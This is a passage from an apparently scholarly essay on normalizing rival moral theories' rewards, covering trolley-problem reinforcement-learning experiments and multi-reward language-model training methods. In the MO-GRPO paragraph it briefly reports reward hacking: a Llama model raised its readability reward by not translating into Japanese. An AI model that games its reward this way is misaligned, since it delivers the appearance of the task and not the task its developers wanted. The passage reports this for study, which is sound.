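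A constant rate can be set without using expected stakes. For example, an anchor could make one unit on the total view equal to one unit on the rival. In Dai's puzzle, the two views would then have equal stakes in the small universe, so the total view would keep its influence there. In the large universe, the total view's stakes would be a million times the rival's.

| Rule | Can produce a cycle | Can follow a plan worse on every theory | Total view loses nearly all influence in the small universe |
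|---|---|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | No | Yes | No |
| Narrow range or variance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Broad range or variance, recalculated with new evidence | Yes, as the scale changes | Yes | No |
| Broad range or variance, fixed prior | No | No | Yes |
| Separate scale for each size | No | Yes | No |
| Nash bargaining over whole policies | No | No | Yes |
| Constant anchor, unadjusted stakes | No | No | No |

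A constant anchor with unadjusted stakes avoids all three problems but allows swamping, which normalization was meant to prevent. A credence of one in a million in the total view would be just enough to decide what the agent does in the large universe. If the models share nothing that could serve as an anchor, the agent has to pick the rate arbitrarily, and Gustafsson's argument only gives it a reason to keep that rate afterward.

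## How the rules behaved in simulated learning agents

Researchers have built several of these rules into programs that learn to act, which shows how the rules behave over a series of decisions. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each one. It learns a policy, a way of choosing actions, that earns as much total reward as possible. A designer who is unsure between two moral theories can write a reward function for each, but has to combine them.

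### Trolley problems on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) made an early attempt in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, using small neural networks and very simple environments. Their agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid while a runaway trolley advances towards X people. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto a side track and hits one bystander instead. During training, X varied from 1 to 10.

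The utilitarian reward function counts everyone harmed, while the deontological one, which represents a morality of rules, counts only harm that the agent causes. Flipping the switch is therefore worth −1 under both theories, but doing nothing is worth −X under the utilitarian theory and 0 under the deontological one.

The simplest approach is to weight the two rewards by credence and add them. If X is 5, the agent should then flip the switch whenever its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.2. Ecoffet and Lehman also tried multiplying the deontological reward by 10, which raises the threshold to about 0.71. The trained agents behaved very differently under the two scalings. The utilitarian reward depends on the number of people harmed and the deontological reward on how far the agent caused the harm, so neither theory shows which scaling is right.

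### Two ways to vote

Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the sum with voting so that each theory's influence would depend on its credence, not the size of its rewards. They call this proportional say, which gives equally probable theories equal say.

In Nash voting, a separate neural network represents each theory, and every network receives the same voting budget for each run. At every step, each network votes for or against each possible move, and larger votes use up more of its budget. The agent multiplies each network's votes by the credence in its theory and makes the move with the highest total. The networks are trained against each other, each to maximize its own theory's reward. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, where no party can gain by changing only its own strategy, not to the Nash bargaining solution.

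Multiplying each theory's budget by its credence, instead of multiplying its vote, can let a trivial distinction change the result. Suppose a vote costs the square of its size, and deontology has a credence of 0.4 and utilitarianism 0.6. Their largest possible votes are √0.4 ≈ 0.63 and √0.6 ≈ 0.77, so utilitarianism wins. If deontology is then split into two versions that agree about the case, each with a credence of 0.2, their combined vote is 2√0.2 ≈ 0.89 and deontology wins.

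Instead of choosing votes, each network in variance voting learns how much future reward its theory would get from each move, given how the agent as a whole behaves. The agent divides these values by their standard deviation before weighting them by credence. Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the states the agent encounters, which makes this a broad rule. They also show that variance voting follows from a form of Nash voting if votes have a quadratic cost, the sequence of states is fixed, and each theory's votes must be a rescaled copy of its true values.

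### Stakes and compromise

Ecoffet and Lehman plot the credences at which behaviour changed. The table instead gives the credence in utilitarianism above which the agent flips the switch, calculated from the rewards by treating each run as a single choice between two outcomes.

| People on the main track | Plain sum | Plain sum, deontology × 10 | Variance voting | Nash voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
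| 2 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

The trained agents showed the same contrast between the voting rules. Under variance voting, they needed less credence in utilitarianism to follow it when more people were in danger. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the track, because both theories' networks used their whole voting budgets on their preferred outcomes. Nash voting became somewhat sensitive to stakes when each run contained two trolley problems and the networks had no information about how serious the second would be, because this gave them a reason to save votes when the first was minor.

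Variance voting owes its sensitivity to the broad scale. Under a narrow one, the more probable theory would have won every two-way choice.

In another environment, diverting the trolley is a compromise between the two theories. Doing so now hits two people and is worth −2 on the utilitarian theory and −1 on the deontological one. Pushing a large man in front of the trolley is worth −1 and −4, and doing nothing is still worth −X and 0. Under variance voting, the agent diverted the trolley when the credences in the two theories were fairly similar. If the three outcomes count equally towards the variance, the rewards imply that it should divert at credences in utilitarianism from about 0.31 to 0.80 when X is 5, and from about 0.14 to 0.80 when X is 10.

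Under Nash voting, the agent essentially never compromised, because the theory with more credence could always get its preferred option, even with a tiny majority. When Ecoffet and Lehman then trained the networks without a fixed opponent, so that neither could plan around the other's preferences, the agent sometimes chose the compromise. This supports the earlier argument that ignorance of the other parties limits strategic voting.

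### An option nobody wants

Variance voting failed in a third environment, which adds a "doomsday" option worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. The option is the worst under both theories, and the agent never chose it. But adding the option made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously flipped the switch.

The new option increases the variance of both theories, but much more for utilitarianism, so the utilitarian preference for saving X people counts for less. If the three outcomes count equally, the credence needed to flip the switch when X is 10 rises from about 0.37 to 0.78. Policy 11 caused the same problem for range normalization. Nash voting was unaffected in this environment.

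Excluding doomsday, as suggested for policy 11, would solve the problem here. But as Ecoffet and Lehman point out, a third theory that favoured doomsday would bring the option back, even if that theory had only a tiny credence.

### When the agent's own choices set the scale

In a fourth environment, a guard protects the large man, so the agent must lie to the guard before it can push the man. Lying without pushing is pointless on the utilitarian theory and wrong on the deontological one. When Ecoffet and Lehman used a standard method called Q-learning, the agent often lied and then didn't push. Q-learning estimated the value of the lie as if the utilitarian network would also control the next move, so that network voted strongly for the lie but was then outvoted on the push.

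They fixed this by training each network on the move the agent actually makes next. The agent then rarely lied without pushing, and they attribute the remaining cases to imperfect training. A fixed exchange rate therefore prevents a plan that is worse on every theory only if the agent also predicts its own later choices correctly.

The variance can also create a loop, because it depends on which states the agent visits, and those depend on the votes. In one constructed example, two equally probable theories disagree about a first choice, with 100 units at stake for each. If the agent follows the second theory, it reaches a state that raises that theory's variance to 1,300, compared with 1,252 for the first. The second theory's votes then shrink slightly, so the first theory wins the choice. This leads the agent to a different state, where the first theory has the higher variance and the second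 wins, so the agent never settles on a policy. Choosing each branch half the time would be stable. A fixed prior over decisions would also break the loop, because the agent's behaviour would no longer affect the variance.

Choosing at random carries its own risk over a long series of decisions. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent favours an act that every other theory regards as a disaster, and at every step the agent picks a theory at random in proportion to its credence. The agent has about a 63 per cent chance of committing the act within 1,000 steps. This is a practical objection to following the Nash bargaining solution's lotteries one decision at a time.

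These experiments illustrate the rules more than they measure them. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version only once. Nash voting was often unstable, and when it was, they published the plot they judged closest to an equilibrium. Their agents show that "equal say" is ambiguous, because both voting rules implement it but lead to different choices. The experiments can't show which rule is right, because the researchers themselves supplied the judgement that an agent should compromise or respond to stakes.

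### Several rewards for one language model

Developers now face a similar problem when they train language models on several rewards at once, such as accuracy and brevity. The weights they choose express priorities rather than credences, but a reward's influence still depends on its scale.

In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The method adds up each answer's rewards, then computes a score by subtracting the group's average total and dividing by the standard deviation of the totals. It then makes the answers with high scores more likely. The reward that varies most between answers tends to have the most influence on the scores.

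Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained models to translate English into accurate and readable Japanese. Under GRPO, a Llama model learned to raise its readability score by not writing in Japanese at all. They then normalized each reward's variance before adding the rewards together. A separate language model rated the resulting translations better than those of the original model 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 35.6 per cent for GRPO's translations.

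Their method is a narrow form of variance normalization because it sets a new scale for each prompt. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method with a further normalization across prompts, and reports better results than GRPO on mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. It also reports that if one objective is much easier than another, the model may concentrate on the easier one however the two are weighted. Giving two rewards equal influence on training therefore doesn't ensure equal progress on both.

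Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from Liu and colleagues' method. In *DVAO*, they used it to train a model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. The model's average accuracy fell from 25.8 to 13.4 per cent, although almost all its answers were short enough. Normalizing each reward separately can't be the whole explanation, because a version that did so without the further step reached 38.8 per cent.

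Jiang and colleagues' own method reached 42.2 per cent. It multiplies each normalized reward by its standard deviation, which cancels the earlier division. If reward k has weight wₖ, value rₖ, mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, an answer's score is

Σ wₖ(rₖ − μₖ) / Σ wₖσₖ.

The method divides every reward by the same denominator, so it keeps the original exchange rates but doesn't give the rewards equal influence. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the original sum and changes only the common denominator. Its largest coding model solved an average of 51.5 per cent of problems on four tests, compared with 48.9 per cent for Liu and colleagues' method and 47.3 per cent for GRPO. But each team tested its own method against its rivals', so these comparisons don't settle which is best.

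*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes measuring each reward's mean and standard deviation once, before this stage of training, because recalculating them as the model changes makes learning unstable. This resembles setting the scale with a fixed prior.

Developers can test a scaling method by counting correct answers, but someone unsure between moral theories or world models has no such independent test. These results therefore show how a scale affects learning, but not which comparison of values is true. Measuring the distance between two reward functions doesn't help either, because methods such as EPIC and STARC first remove differences of scale so that two functions with the same preferences count as identical. Correlation also ignores scale. In the ten-policy example, the correlation between the two models' utilities is −1/3, and it would stay the same if policy 10 saved a billion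 times as many lives.

### Doing without a single reward

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, question whether one reward function can represent morality. Their paper is conceptual and does not test any rules. They argue that a single number allows an action to be good in only one respect, but smoking a cigarette, for example, can be good for immediate pleasure and bad for health.

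One of their examples comes from earlier work by David Abel and colleagues. An agent doesn't know whether the ethical act is to bake a cake, with a reward of 1, or to kill three people, with a reward of 3. It can ask first, which has the highest expected reward. If it couldn't ask, considered both possibilities equally likely and got 0 for the wrong act, killing would have an expected reward of 1.5 and baking 0.5. Multiplying the cake's reward by 4 would reverse the choice, so the example assumes a common scale.

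Knoks and Slavkovik prefer an approach by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that gives each value its own reward function and ranks the values in a strict order. The agent maximizes the highest value first and uses the others only to break ties, so it needs no exchange rate between them. They object, however, that the order is the same in every situation, although a promise might matter more than someone's welfare in one case and less in another. A strict order also lets the smallest gain in the top value outweigh any loss in the rest, which is an extreme form of swamping.

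*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) lets the weights depend on the situation and even on the action. A robot that can't reliably predict one action's consequences might give utilitarianism less credence when evaluating that action. This can make the robot reject an action that every theory prefers. Suppose one theory values actions A and B at 10 and 9, and another values them at 2 and 1. If the first theory's credence is 0.1 for A but 0.5 for B, A scores 2.8 and B scores 5. Szabo and Modgil defend such results as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

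### Rival values in a single world

None of the experiments described here varied the world model. Ecoffet and Lehman's two theories have the trolley going to the same place and hitting the same people, and differ only in how bad each result is. The experiments therefore tested the rules on rival values, as in the moral case, but not on rival sets of states and laws.

*Policy Aggregation* (2024) calculates a policy's expected reward from how often the policy leads to each action in each state, and applies every reward function to the same frequencies. Rival world models would predict different frequencies for the same policy, possibly over different states. An agent also couldn't learn a false model's values from experience, because the events that model predicts might never happen. It would have to practise in a separate simulation of each model.

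De Blanc's two corridors would make a simple test. A designer could write a reward function for each corridor and train an agent that doesn't know which one it is in. To use variance voting, the designer would first have to decide which situations count towards each model's variance.
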